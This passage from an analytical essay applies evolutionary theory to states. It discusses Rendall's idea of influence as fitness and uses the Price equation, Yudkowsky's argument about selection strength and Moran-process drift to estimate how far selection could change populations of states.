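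- **Fidelity of inheritance (*H*)** is how closely offspring resemble their parents.
- **Abundance of variation (*V*)** is how much the members differ.
- **Competition (*α*)** is how far one member's reproduction reduces another's.
- **Continuity (*C*)** is how far members with similar traits have similar success. Where it is high, a population can improve by small steps.
- **Dependence on intrinsic character (*S*)** is how far differences in reproduction come from the members' own traits, as opposed to outside events such as a lightning strike.

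Nobody has measured all five for states, so the scores below are rough judgements.

| Property | Bacteria in a flask | Firms | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of inheritance | High | Low to medium | Low to medium |
| Abundance of variation | High | High | Medium |
| Competition | High once food runs short | High within an industry | Low today, higher in the past |
| Continuity | Medium to high | Medium | Probably low |
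| Dependence on intrinsic character | High | Medium | Low |

Bacteria score well on almost every criterion. Fewer than one in a hundred divisions of the gut bacterium *E. coli* introduces a new mutation, but a flask can hold billions of cells, so new variants appear all the time. When an antibiotic is present, whether a cell divides depends largely on its own genes.

Firms come closer to reproducing than critics sometimes allow. Former employees of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chip maker, founded both Intel and AMD and took Fairchild's methods with them. But most new firms have no such parent, and a recession can ruin even a well-run firm.

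States pass on their courts more faithfully than their politics, and some two hundred governments with similar ministries offer only moderate variation.

*Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations*, a 2022 article by another philosopher, develops Godfrey-Smith's claim that competition over reproduction is a core feature of paradigm Darwinian populations. States hardly compete in this way. Existing states already hold nearly all habitable land, so a new state has to form out of an old one. When South Sudan seceded in 2011, it took about three-quarters of Sudan's oil production with it. The secession badly hurt Sudan but did not prevent any other state from producing a new one.

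Continuity, the condition that small improvements reliably bring small rewards, is harder to judge. In eighteenth-century Poland a single deputy could break up a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed, and historians often count this rule among the causes of the state's weakness. If they are right, two nearly identical constitutions could have had very different results, and states would not meet the condition.

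States score worst on intrinsic character, because their survival has depended so much on location and on recognition by other governments. A state's own institutions may affect which enemies it has and whether other governments recognize it, so the score is not zero. But where location and other governments' decisions mostly determine which states survive, we can learn little from the survivors about which institutions work.

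Godfrey-Smith adds three properties that bear on whether things made of many parts, such as animals or bee colonies, reproduce in the full sense. The first is a bottleneck, meaning that the new individual starts from a very small part of the old one, as a human being starts from a single cell. A trait of that small part then spreads to the whole. The second is having specialised reproductive parts, such as a queen bee. The third is integration, or how much the parts depend on one another.

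The *Mayflower* brought about a hundred passengers to Plymouth in 1620. This small group of founders was a bottleneck, and their religion influenced the colony for generations. South Sudan had no such bottleneck, because it began with millions of people. States are well integrated, but they have no part that specialises in founding other states. Secession is therefore more like cutting a plant in two than like birth.

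### Ten states and no newcomers

The philosophers disagree about whether natural selection would occur in a world of ten states that do not weaken with age. In this world, strong states sometimes conquer weak ones, but no state copies another and no new state ever appears.

| Account | What it calls this | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Charbonneau | Not evolution by natural selection | Nothing replaces the conquered states, so there is no new generation |
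| Bourrat | Weak natural selection | Some states last longer than others |
| Papale | Minimal natural selection | Fitness differs and the population has memory, but it does not regenerate |
| Zhang and Li | Weak selection at most | States differ in survival, but none has offspring |
| Godfrey-Smith | Culling, in the grey area outside his definition | No differences in reproduction |

These philosophers disagree more about what to call the process than about what it would do. They would all expect it to change the mix of states, but not to produce anything as complex as an eye.

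Numbers show how far the mix could change. Let the ten states have readiness for war of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, an average of 5.5. The five least ready fall, and the average of the rest is 8. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change that Godfrey-Smith discusses in the 2007 paper, divides the change in an average into two parts:

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*) + average change within the members that remain.

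Here *z* is a state's readiness and *w* is its success relative to the average. When only survival matters, each survivor counts as its own offspring. Half the states survive, so *w* is 2 for those that survive and 0 for those that don't. The covariance of *w* and *z* is (2 × 40) ÷ 10 − 5.5 = 2.5, which accounts for the whole rise in average readiness from 5.5 to 8.

Even then, the five weak states may have fallen because they lay between two powerful rivals, and would have fallen however ready they were. For Godfrey-Smith, selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait help to cause the differences in success. If the states fell because of their location, average readiness would have risen by 2.5 without any selection for readiness.

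Once conquest stops, every survivor has the same *w*, so the covariance and the first term of the equation are both zero. If conquest resumes, the average can rise from 8 to 10, but only if every state except the readiest is eliminated. Ten states allow at most nine eliminations, after which only one state remains and there is no variation left. Survivors can also take land from one another without destroying any state. The readiest state might come to rule most of the territory, as an aspen spreads over a hillside, while the number of states stayed at five.

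The second part of the equation covers states that change themselves. A state at 8 might reorganise its army and reach 11. Selection did not produce that reform, but could act on it afterwards if the reformed state outlasted the others. Each further improvement would have to come from one of the few states still left.

The limit would disappear if new states replaced the conquered ones. Suppose the five survivors each founded one state on the conquered land, and each daughter state came within a point or two of its parent's readiness. The daughter of the state at 10 might start at 11 or 12. A second round of conquest could then leave a survivor with higher readiness than any of the original ten states had, even if none of those ten had ever reformed.

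## Influence as the measure of success among great powers

A state can take land, trade and allies from its neighbours without destroying any of them, so these gains don't show up in a count of surviving states. Rendall uses such gains to repair Waltz's argument. He accepts that competition seldom decides which states survive, but argues that it decides which of them become great powers and keep that rank.

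### From survival to influence

The argument for measuring success by influence starts from how easy it has become for states to survive. Rendall notes that Norway, Niger and North Korea have all survived with very different governments and policies. If states can survive with almost any policy, competition to survive can't favour one policy over another.

Staying a great power is harder than surviving as a state. The Correlates of War Project lists nine states as major powers at some time since 1816, and all but Britain, the United States and China have lost that rank at least once.

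Rendall then argues that a theory of international politics should concentrate on these few states, because they set the terms for the rest. Corner shops outnumber Walmarts, but the giant chains shape the market, and more states resemble Romania than Russia, but the great powers shape international politics. How common a trait is in biology depends on how many organisms carry it, but in a market it also depends on the size of the firms that carry it. He takes this point about size from the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whose *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) revived evolutionary economics. In their account, profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink, so the profitable firms' methods make up a growing share of the industry's activity, even if no firm closes.

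From these premises Rendall derives a new definition of a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. He prefers influence to power because a state can have power and leave it unused, as the United States did between the world wars. Influence also includes effects that nobody intended. The definition covers both parts of biological fitness, since an influential state is more likely to last as a great power and others are more likely to copy it.

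Rendall concludes that states that become great powers and remain so will tend to behave as if they were trying to maximize their influence, whatever their leaders want. He quotes the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who imagined asking a seventh-century Arab warrior why he fought and being told that Allah and his Prophet willed it. Rendall argues that such convictions are common among great powers because states that hold them are more successful at conquest.

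### Sweden and Prussia

Sweden and Prussia show how far security and influence can diverge. Sweden was a great power in the seventeenth century, then dropped out of the competition and, by Rendall's account, had three centuries of relative tranquillity. Prussia rose instead, fought repeatedly, united Germany, and led it into two bids to dominate Europe that ended in partition. A government would do better to imitate Sweden if it wanted security, and Prussia if it wanted influence.

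Some German leaders put the choice in nearly these terms. During the 1911 crisis with France over Morocco, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, complained that without a firmer stand Germany might as well become a client of Japan, "make money without interference and develop into ninnies". By Rendall's definition, the German Empire was fitter than Sweden, although it lasted only 47 years. He admits that this may sound perverse, but says that is because people tend to associate fitness with well-being.

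Prussia and Sweden make a good comparison in one respect, because they were about the same size when their paths diverged. In the 1740s Prussia and the Swedish realm, which then included Finland, each had a little over two million people. But Sweden looks more like an expansionist state that failed and then changed its mind than a cautious one that escaped competition. It lost most of its Baltic empire to Russia and its allies in a war that ended in 1721, attacked Russia in 1741 and again in 1788 in the hope of recovering its position, and lost Finland in 1809. It has stayed out of war only since 1814.

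### Counting by share

If success is measured by influence, a trait can spread while the set of states stays the same. In a hypothetical example, four great powers hold all the world's power, and each state's share of it roughly represents its influence.

| State | Strategic culture | Share of power at the start | Share fifty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Expansionist | 20% | 35% |
| B | Expansionist | 10% | 5% |
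| C | Cautious | 40% | 35% |
| D | Cautious | 30% | 25% |
| A and B together | Expansionist | 30% | 40% |

Two of the four states are expansionist throughout, so a count of states shows no change. Weighted by power, expansionism has risen from 30 to 40 per cent. If *s* is a state's share at the start and *w* its later share divided by its earlier one, the change is the sum of *s*(*w* − 1) over the expansionist states:

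0.2 × 0.75 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.10.

B lost half its power when its gamble failed, but A gained more from its success than B lost. A culture can therefore gain influence even if it ruins many of the states that have it.

Suppose that D sees how well A has done and becomes expansionist too. The expansionist share rises to 65 per cent. Rendall would credit A with this increase too, since he counts imitators towards a state's fitness. But only ten of the 35 points gained came from some states doing better than others, while the other 25 came from emulation.

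Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated growth of this kind. They placed 50 states on a grid of 30 by 30 provinces and gave each a fixed "confidence factor". A state judges its neighbours' strength correctly but multiplies its own by this factor. It attacks the neighbour it thinks it can most easily beat, if it puts its chances of winning above one half. A state with 100 units of resources and a factor of 2 believes it has 200, so it will attack a neighbour with 150, while a state with a factor of 1 would not. The states' real resources then determine the odds of winning, and the winner takes a province. When a state loses its capital, its remaining provinces become new states with the same confidence factor.

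Overconfident states took over in the simulations even though they started more wars against stronger opponents. When fighting itself used up no resources, the typical survivor overestimated its own strength under every combination of settings tested, by about 60 per cent on average. Johnson and colleagues compare overconfidence to buying more lottery tickets, because many bold states perish but a few win several wars in a row, and each win makes the next one easier. Bold states also tend to attack the same weak neighbour at the same time, so it has to divide its forces.

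The model provides a mechanism for Rendall's claim that competition favours risk-takers, but under conditions that help them. Their advantage shrinks as war uses up more resources. States in the model can't form defensive alliances, and most runs ended with one state ruling the whole grid. No state came to rule all of Europe, because coalitions defeated Napoleon and Hitler. Johnson and colleagues don't claim that overconfidence is still an advantage today.

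### Selection among politicians

Those coalitions puzzle Rendall too. If great powers behave as if they want influence, more of them should join a successful aggressor and share the spoils, but they usually resist it. He explains this by arguing that competition also goes on inside states, among the people who want to lead them.

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1960s. Many naturalists had assumed that animals evolve to do what is good for their group, but critics pointed out that an animal that looks after itself will usually leave more offspring than its self-sacrificing neighbours, even if the group suffers. In "multilevel selection" theory, both effects can occur, and their relative strength depends on the case. The same tension exists in firms, since a company does better if its staff work long hours for low pay, but each employee does better by looking out for himself.

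Expansionism can spread in the world while declining within every country, if the more expansionist countries gain enough power. In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each start with half the world's power. Expansionists make up 80 per cent of politicians in A and 20 per cent in B, or 50 per cent overall when weighted by power. Their shares then fall to 70 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B. If A meanwhile grows to 70 per cent of world power, the overall share rises to 52 per cent (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 10). If A grows only to 60 per cent, the overall share falls to 46 per cent.

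Rendall thinks Waltz overlooked domestic politics. Waltz argued that a "hardy political survivor" such as Saddam Hussein would never take suicidal risks with nuclear weapons. But if leaders need risky policies to keep their supporters, the leaders who survive will be those who adopt them. Slenzok, in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, also faults neorealists for treating each state as a single actor.

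The history of nationalism fits the two-level account. The French Revolution showed that nationalism could raise huge armies, yet for decades afterwards European monarchs sidelined nationalists because the idea threatened their right to rule. Nationalism therefore made states stronger but harmed the careers of people who promoted it. By the late nineteenth century governments had learned to use nationalism to their advantage, so it helped politicians at home as well as states abroad. Rendall connects this to the two world wars.

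Rendall thinks democracy has the opposite effect. Citizens die in wars and fund them through taxes, and most people care more about keeping what they have than about gaining more, so they tend to elect politicians who seek security. Tang (2010), in *Social evolution of international politics*, had already argued that the world evolved from one in which states grabbed power into one in which most seek security. Tang attributed the change to international politics itself, whereas Rendall attributes it to the spread of democracy within states.

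Rendall uses worker-managed firms to explain why democracies don't lose out to more ambitious rivals. These firms put more weight on keeping jobs, and possibly on safety, than on profit. Rosa Luxemburg predicted that they would have to exploit their workers like any other firm or go broke. But they fail no more often than conventional firms, and are apparently rare because people seldom start them. Workers who share the earnings are more motivated and need less supervision. Similarly, he argues, the Western democracies tried less hard than the Soviet Union to expand their influence in the Cold War, but were productive enough to make up the difference.

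The comparison has limits. Worker-run firms compete successfully in industries where both kinds of firm exist, but those may be the industries that suit them. Much of the West's strength came from the United States, which had a continent's worth of land and resources. The United States is also an awkward example of a security-seeking democracy, since Rendall himself says its support for NATO's expansion raised its influence but reduced its security, and he attributes its behaviour to an expansionist strategic culture. If domestic selection explains restraint and international selection explains aggression, the theory needs a way to predict which will prevail, or it will be consistent with either outcome.

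It is also unclear how Darwinian the domestic level is. Defeated politicians do not obviously leave fewer political offspring than victorious ones. The continuity between elections comes from voters' preferences, and voters choose candidates partly for what they promise to do. Voters resemble the researcher in Charbonneau's thought experiment, who rebuilds each batch of bacteria from her records.

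### Luck and circularity

Critics have long complained that realism explains influence by power and then infers power from influence. Rendall argues that his definition avoids this circularity because fitness is expected influence, and a state may have more or less influence than expected. If a lion catches the faster of two gazelles, the slower one was still less fit. He also does not think that a state becomes fitter by exerting influence through "dumb luck".

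This answers the logical objection but leaves a practical one. We have no way to measure a state's expected influence in advance, as we can time a gazelle before a lion chases it. Prussia shows the difficulty. By the end of 1761 Frederick the Great was close to defeat by Austria, Russia and France. In January 1762 the Russian empress Elizabeth died, and her successor, who admired Frederick, made peace and soon offered him troops. Had she lived another year, Prussia might have lost its place among the great powers, and historians would be explaining how its militarism ruined it. As with Waltz's claim about prudence, a fair test would have to rate each state's strategic culture before its later rank was known.

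A state's measured success also depends on the period chosen. Rendall holds that extreme nationalism made Germany and Japan fitter in the short run by mobilizing their people in the 1930s, but less fit in the long run by uniting their enemies. Both claims are plausible, but unless one fixes the period in advance, either a rise or a fall in influence can count as confirmation. Rendall also judged in 2022 that invading Ukraine had increased Russia's short-term expected influence. By March 2024, the invasion had brought Finland and Sweden into NATO.

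One problem with measuring success by influence is that the term is too broad. If it includes unintended effects, the collapse of the Soviet Union was among the most influential events in international relations, yet nobody would call collapsing a sign of fitness.

In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer (2009) objected to Waltz that a theory without rational states cannot explain how great powers behave. The same objection applies here. Rendall replies, in effect, that such a theory can explain what kind of state becomes a great power. He does not try to predict particular decisions in Washington or Moscow.

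### What great powers actually do

No critic seems to have answered Rendall's article directly, but two earlier studies bear on its main prediction. Rudloff (2013) used models from economics to test whether major powers seek as much power as possible or only enough to be secure. The data for 1820 to 2000 as a whole gave little support to either hypothesis. Taken separately, the years before the First World War and after the Second fitted security-seeking better.

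The result for the years before 1914 is more damaging because few great powers were then fully democratic. Domestic selection for caution should therefore have been weak, and competition for influence strong. However, a state might gain influence by diplomacy without adding to its power, as Austria did under Metternich.

In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) compared eighteen cases of sharp relative decline among great powers since 1870. They found that declining states often retrenched, meaning they cut military spending, shifted burdens to allies and avoided disputes. According to a passage from their work quoted by the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, 40 per cent of the fifteen that retrenched recovered their rank, and none of the others did.

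Six of the fifteen states that retrenched recovered, while none of the three others did. If retrenchment made no difference and the six recoveries were spread at random among the eighteen cases, there would be about a 27 per cent chance that none of those three recovered. So the figures are weak evidence that retrenchment works. But they make it hard to assume that an expansionist culture always helps a state stay on top, since a declining power may keep more influence by doing less.

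### Culture, coal and size

Strategic cultures may not last long enough for selection to act on them. The American, German and Japanese reversals of the 1940s had precedents. Sweden gave up expansion after its defeats. Bismarck fought three wars to unite Germany, then spent two decades trying to avoid another. Within a few years of his dismissal in 1890, his successors were demanding colonies and a battle fleet. Russia's imperial ideology, however, has lasted much longer.

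In Rendall's account, fitness depends on material resources such as coal as well as on culture. This makes the theory more realistic but weakens the part about inheritance, because coal stays in the ground when a government falls and goes to whoever holds the land. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815, Prussia wanted all of Saxony but received only part of it. As compensation it got territory on the Rhine that made it a guard against France. The Ruhr coalfield, which later powered German industry, lay in Prussia's western lands, but the coal was not a product of Prussian tradition.

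Over the long run, size and resources probably explain a state's rank better than culture does. Rendall's own account of the Cold War supports this, since the Soviet Union competed harder but lost to a rival with a larger economic base. Culture seems to explain the exceptions, such as the modest influence of the United States between the wars and the outsized influence of Germany and Japan in the 1930s.

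Large states owe some of their size to earlier expansion, as Prussia did, so a statistical comparison that controlled for size would leave out some of what an expansionist culture had achieved. Comparing Sweden and Prussia in the 1740s is therefore useful, though one pair of states is not enough to separate the effects of culture from those of generalship or luck.

### Rank and population

In the table of four great powers, all four states survived A's rise with their cultures unchanged. If the population consists of states, it did not evolve, because only each state's influence changed.

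One way to rescue the argument is to treat provinces as the members of the population, much as Papale treats an aspen as a population of trunks. When Prussia seized Silesia, about a million people came under Prussian taxes and conscription, so the Prussian way of governing gained territory at the expense of the Austrian one. This approach works for conquest but less well for the influence a state gains through trade, alliances or prestige, because an ally keeps its own institutions.

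Another possibility is to treat the great powers themselves as the population, whose membership changes whenever a state gains or loses that rank. Rendall compares great powers to gamblers in the casino at Monte Carlo. A visitor can explain why everyone at the top table bets so recklessly without knowing their motives, because only people who stake large sums get to play there. This kind of selection explains why great powers are more aggressive than the average state, and it doesn't require any state to be created or destroyed.

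Measuring success by influence also requires no inheritance beyond a state's resemblance to its own recent past. Great powers rarely produce new great powers, and when one falls, any replacement comes from outside the group. For boldness to accumulate, the newcomers would have to get it from the existing great powers. The United States is the one clear case of a great power's offspring becoming a great power itself. It inherited much from Britain, but it also spent several decades as a rich country with a small army. Japan did not descend from a great power, but it copied the great powers' armed forces and by 1905 had defeated one of them, Russia.

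## How far selection and chance can change a population of two hundred or of five

In the example of four great powers, expansionism's share of the world's power rose by 35 points. Ten of those points came from some states doing better than others, and 25 from one state copying another. The Price equation separates these two effects in any population, as it did for the ten states and their readiness for war. One can also use it to estimate how much selection could achieve among two hundred states that seldom die, and how much that leaves to chance and to governments that change course.

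### The Price equation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives the formula in a form that, with slightly simpler symbols, is

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

- *z* is the value of a trait in one member of the population. If a state either has the trait or lacks it, *z* is 1 or 0.
- *Z* is the average of *z*, which for such a trait is the share of states that have it. Δ*Z* is the change in that average over the period.
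- *w* is a member's relative success: the share of the later population that comes from it, divided by its share of the earlier one. A state that survives comes from itself.
- Δ*z* is the difference between a member's trait and the trait of whatever comes from it, including its own later self.
- E is the average over the earlier population, and Cov is the covariance, meaning the average of a product minus the product of the averages.

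The equation follows from these definitions alone. The later average is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)), which equals E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Subtracting the earlier average, E(*z*), gives the change in the average, E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*). Because *w* averages one, E(*wz*) − E(*z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*. The remaining part, E(*w*Δ*z*), is the equation's second term.

Gardner calls the first term selection and the second transmission, which covers every change that isn't selection. Among states, transmission would include reform, revolution, copying and neglect.

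Luck can affect the first term. If *w* is the success that each state happened to have, a run of accidents can produce a covariance even when the trait makes no difference to success. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* also makes this point. Gardner addresses the problem by replacing *w* with expected success, averaged over everything that might have happened. This is easy in a model, where the risks are known, but very hard with historical states.

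Some biologists think the Price equation is uninformative. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you must score one goal more than your opponent. Gardner points out that a child learning football does need to know this. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, replies that he had called the equation a mathematical tautology himself and meant no criticism by it. Mathematicians often rewrite a quantity in an equivalent form because the new form is easier to reason with.

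Both sides accept that the equation cannot forecast anything by itself, because it covers one round of change and needs new risks for the next. But Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, points out that when a population has only two types, the average determines the proportion of each, so the equation can be applied repeatedly without further assumptions. The examples below therefore have two types and constant risks.

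### A century among two hundred states

Suppose there are 200 states, and 100 of them have a trait that cuts the yearly risk of death from 0.15 per cent to 0.05 per cent. The average risk of 0.1 per cent is about the yearly rate at which states have been permanently conquered since 1816. A threefold difference in risk is generous for any single trait.

Over a century, a state with the trait survives with probability 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 95.1 per cent, and a state without it with probability 0.9985¹⁰⁰, or 86.1 per cent. About 95 of the first hundred and 86 of the second should remain. The average chance of survival is 90.6 per cent, so *w* is 95.1 ÷ 90.6 = 1.05 for states with the trait and 0.95 for the others. No state changes its trait, so the second term is zero, and

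Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) = 0.5 × 1.05 − 0.5 = 0.025.

The trait's share rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent in a hundred years.

Chance would make the outcome vary from one such century to another. The number of survivors in each group is like the number of heads in a hundred tosses of a biased coin, which gives the final share a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. A typical result therefore lies between 51.3 and 53.7 per cent, and in about 2 per cent of such centuries the helpful trait would not increase its share.

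This calculation assumes that state deaths are independent, which they are not. If they came in clusters of five with a common cause, as when Germany overran Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg in 1940, the standard deviation would be about √5 times as large, or 2.6 points. Chance would then typically change the share by as much as a century of selection does.

Now give the same population the death rates of firms, 5 per cent a year with the trait and 15 per cent without.

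| | States, over a century | Firms, over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk with the trait | 0.05% | 5% |
| Yearly risk without it | 0.15% | 15% |
| Survivors with the trait, of 100 | 95 | 60 |
| Survivors without it, of 100 | 86 | 20 |
| Trait's share at the end | 52.5% | 75% |
| Standard deviation of that share | 1.2 points | 4 points |

Among the firms, the share passes 73 per cent in the ninth year and reaches 75 per cent in the tenth. The trait cuts the risk of disappearing by the same proportion in both cases, but firms disappear roughly a hundred times as fast as states. Among the states, the share would take about 1,100 years to reach 75 per cent, and by then fewer than 80 of the 200 would be left.

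States used to die more often. The longer list, which includes the kingdoms that colonisers absorbed, has about 1.1 deaths per 100 states per year from 1816 to 2016. If the annual risk of death were 0.5 per cent for states with the trait and 1.5 per cent for those without it, the trait's share would reach 73 per cent in a century. A trait that protected states against nineteenth-century empires could therefore have spread a good deal by elimination alone, but one that protects them against today's rare conquests could not.

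### When governments change the trait themselves

The calculations above assume that each state keeps the trait it started with. Suppose instead that half of the 86 survivors without the trait adopt it during the century. For each of these 43 states, Δ*z* is 1. The trait is then present in 138 of the 181 survivors, or 76 per cent. Selection contributed 2.5 percentage points of the rise and adoption about 24.

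Governments can undo selection just as quickly. If no state adopts the trait and five of the 95 survivors that have it give it up, 90 of the 181 have it at the end, slightly under half, which cancels the effect of a century of selection. Among two hundred states, one government changing its policy moves the share by half a point, a change that takes selection about twenty years.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, used simulated singers to show how misleading a trend can be when the second term is large. Over twenty generations, each of 1,000 singers learned from five singers of the previous generation. In the first version, singers with simpler songs attracted more pupils, so selection favoured simplicity. In the second, pupils chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled in something more predictable. In the third, elaborate songs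 brought prestige and pupils, so selection favoured complexity, but the forgetting outweighed it. Songs grew steadily simpler in all three versions, and the graphs look almost identical.

Biologists can usually ignore the second term because cells copy DNA without regard to what it encodes, so copying errors aren't biased in any direction that matters to the organism. People, by contrast, adapt what they copy to their own purposes. Nettle cites experiments in which each participant reproduces what the previous one produced. Every version has exactly one successor, so selection is impossible, yet regular grammar and rhythms typical of human music appear within a few generations.

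The spread of central banks among states is probably a trend of this kind. In 1900 fewer than twenty countries had one, and now nearly all do. Hardly any state ceased to exist because it lacked one. Existing governments founded central banks, and new states set them up at independence.

A government may also copy a rival because it fears conquest, and Waltz would count that as a result of competition. In the equation, this copying still falls in the second term, because no state had to die. The split between the two terms also depends on what one counts. If the members of the population are practices, the 43 adoptions are births, the practice has grown from 100 instances to 138 while its alternative has fallen from 100 to 43, and the whole gain of 26 points moves into the covariance. Nettle finds this change of unit useful only where each new instance has a few clear sources. It fits constitutions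 poorly, since each has about nine parents, though Frank allows for multiple parents by assigning each ancestor a fraction of the descendant.

### Winnowing and evolving

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the Price equation to argue that companies do not evolve in the way organisms do. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had written that natural selection would continue forever because selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky thought this argument ignored how strong the selection pressure was.

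Yudkowsky gives 768 generations as the time a new gene with a 3 per cent advantage takes to spread, which matches the usual approximation, 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s*, for a population *N* of 100,000 and an advantage *s* of 0.03. Only then can another gene that depends on the first become useful. DNA lasts long enough for this because copying introduces only about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. A company's character depends heavily on its senior people, who can't be copied when it founds a subsidiary. Yudkowsky argues that if great-great-grandchildren no longer resemble their great-great-grandparents, the effects of selection more than four generations back are lost. In the invented example of taxation, where the slope between parent and offspring states was 0.5, only a sixteenth of an advantage would remain after four generations.

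Yudkowsky grants that incompetent companies go bankrupt, so the ones we see are more competent on average than all those that were founded. He compares this with stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be in the sky when we look. But a star that happens to burn longer doesn't make future stars burn longer, so astronomers should not expect stars to contain intricate parts that seem designed to save fuel.

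Suppose that new states keep appearing and that each has an even chance of having the trait, whatever the existing states are like. At the same annual risks of 0.05 and 0.15 per cent, states with the trait last 2,000 years on average and the others 667. In the long run there will be three states with the trait for every one without it, and the share with the trait will stay at 75 per cent. If each new state's chance of having the trait instead matched the trait's share among surviving states, that share would keep rising towards 100 per cent. A second improvement could then spread through states that already had the first.

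Yudkowsky measures the difference in bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A complex feature of a company takes hundreds of bits to specify. People supply nearly all of them when they design it, and whether the company then goes bankrupt adds "a handful". For states, removing half of the population provides at most one bit, because at best it separates the half with some feature from the half without it. If 0.1 per cent of states disappear each year, half are gone after about 700 years. Reducing two hundred states to one, with no new states forming, provides at most log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and reducing five to one provides at most 2.3, too few in either case to specify the first sentence of a constitution.

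His essay ends with a list of conditions that together produce enough selection to build complex adaptations.

| Condition | Among states |
|---|---|
| Members replicate | Rarely, through colonies and secession |
| Their characteristics vary substantially | Moderately, and less than in 1820 |
| Their reproduction varies substantially | Yes: Britain left dozens of daughter states and most states have left none |
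| The same characteristics go on being correlated with reproduction | No: sea power led to colonies, and so to daughter states, until the empires broke up |
| Characteristics pass on accurately over a long line of descent | Law codes sometimes do, forms of government seldom |
| New members often make up a large part of those that can reproduce | Around 1960, but the UN has admitted only one new state since 2007 |
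| All of this lasts for many rounds | No |

States most clearly fail the last condition. Many new states formed between 1945 and 1991, but they amounted to one round of reproduction, and almost none of them has produced others.

In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that firms copy a successful idea without reproducing. Another cited Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, in which the unit of selection is the business plan rather than the company, and a third doubted that people copy business plans accurately enough. The most important reply for states came from a reader who accepted Yudkowsky's conditions for complex structures but denied that only complexity matters. For example, self-copying machines might stop only when a separate braking circuit switches them off. If one machine loses the circuit through a copying error, its descendants never stop, and they soon outnumber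 everything else. This takes a single step and builds nothing, but the consequences could be enormous.

Colonial conquest was something like a single step of selection. It removed most of the states that ruled through vassals within about a century, but it invented no new form of government, and centralised states already existed. If a war among five great powers left only one, that power's institutions would go from a fifth of the great powers to all of them in one round. Those institutions might be no better designed than before, and might have contributed little to the victory.

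### Takeover by luck

Biologists call change by chance alone drift, and it is weaker in large populations because accidents cancel out. It should therefore be strong among two hundred states, a small population by biological standards, and stronger still among five, which barely count as a population.

Suppose three of five great powers have the protective trait from the earlier example. The chance that all five survive a century, leaving the trait's share at 60 per cent, is 0.951³ × 0.861², or 64 per cent. If exactly one state falls, there is about a one-in-three chance that it is one with the trait, because more states have the trait than lack it. The trait's share would then drop to 50 per cent, even though states with it are only about a third as likely to fall as those without it.

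Biologists often study drift with a model that the Australian statistician Patrick Moran published in 1958. The population has a fixed number of members, *N*. At each step one member produces a copy of itself, and the copy replaces another member picked at random. Suppose that one newcomer of a different type arrives, and that its type is *r* times as likely as any other to be the one that copies itself. Pecho, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Replacers and their evolutionary stability in the Moran process on graphs*, give the standard formula for the probability that the newcomer's descendants eventually take over:

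probability of takeover = (1 − 1/*r*) ÷ (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ).

The newcomer's type starts with one member. Each time its number changes, it is *r* times as likely to gain a member as to lose one, until it either dies out or makes up the whole population of *N*. When *r* is 1, the type has no advantage, and its probability of taking over is 1/*N*.

| Relative success *r* | Takeover among 5 | Takeover among 200 |
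|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (a handicap) | 0.16 | less than one in ten billion |
| 1 (no difference) | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 1.1 | 0.24 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Among two hundred, a 10 per cent advantage makes takeover eighteen times as likely as it would be by luck alone, and a 10 per cent handicap makes it practically impossible. Among five, the same advantage raises the probability only from 0.20 to 0.24, and a type with the handicap still takes over about one time in six. An observer who found five great powers with the same institutions could therefore infer very little about whether those institutions had helped. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs drift when *N* times the advantage is well above one. That product is 20 for two hundred members and 0.5 for five. Even a type that copies itself twice as readily as the others fails to take over a population of five nearly half the time.

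These contests would take a long time to settle if each step were the death of a state. When a newcomer with no advantage takes over a population of five, it needs sixteen replacements on average. At a death rate of 0.1 per cent a year, five states would have one death every two hundred years on average, so the takeover would take about 3,200 years.

The model fits states badly in other ways too. When a state dies, the winner usually annexes its land and the number of states falls by one, whereas in the model a copy of another member takes the empty place. A power that loses its rank may give way to one from outside the group, as European powers did to the United States and Japan. Members of the model never change type, and *r* stays the same whatever the others do, but states reform themselves and form coalitions against any state that grows too strong.

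Pecho and colleagues analyse a variant that captures a little of this last point. Its members, called "replacers", always displace a member of the other type when they copy themselves, if they can reach one. If all members can reach one another, any resident that reproduces displaces a lone newcomer, and the newcomer's type takes over with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 1/*r*)ᴺ⁻¹. Among five, a newcomer with *r* = 2 succeeds with probability 0.20 instead of 0.52, and one with *r* = 1.1 with probability 0.08 instead of 0.24. Among two hundred, neither has any real chance. Pecho and colleagues describe the result as "survival of the first".

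The protection depends on which members can displace which. In a large population arranged in a ring, where each member can displace only its two neighbours, a newcomer with *r* = 2 takes over about a third of the time. Most states are closer to the ring, while great powers are closer to a population in which any member can displace any other. Pecho and colleagues were thinking of cells and fungi, but their result suggests that established powers could keep out a better system of government for as long as they stay united against an outsider.

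### Hanson's "cultural drift"

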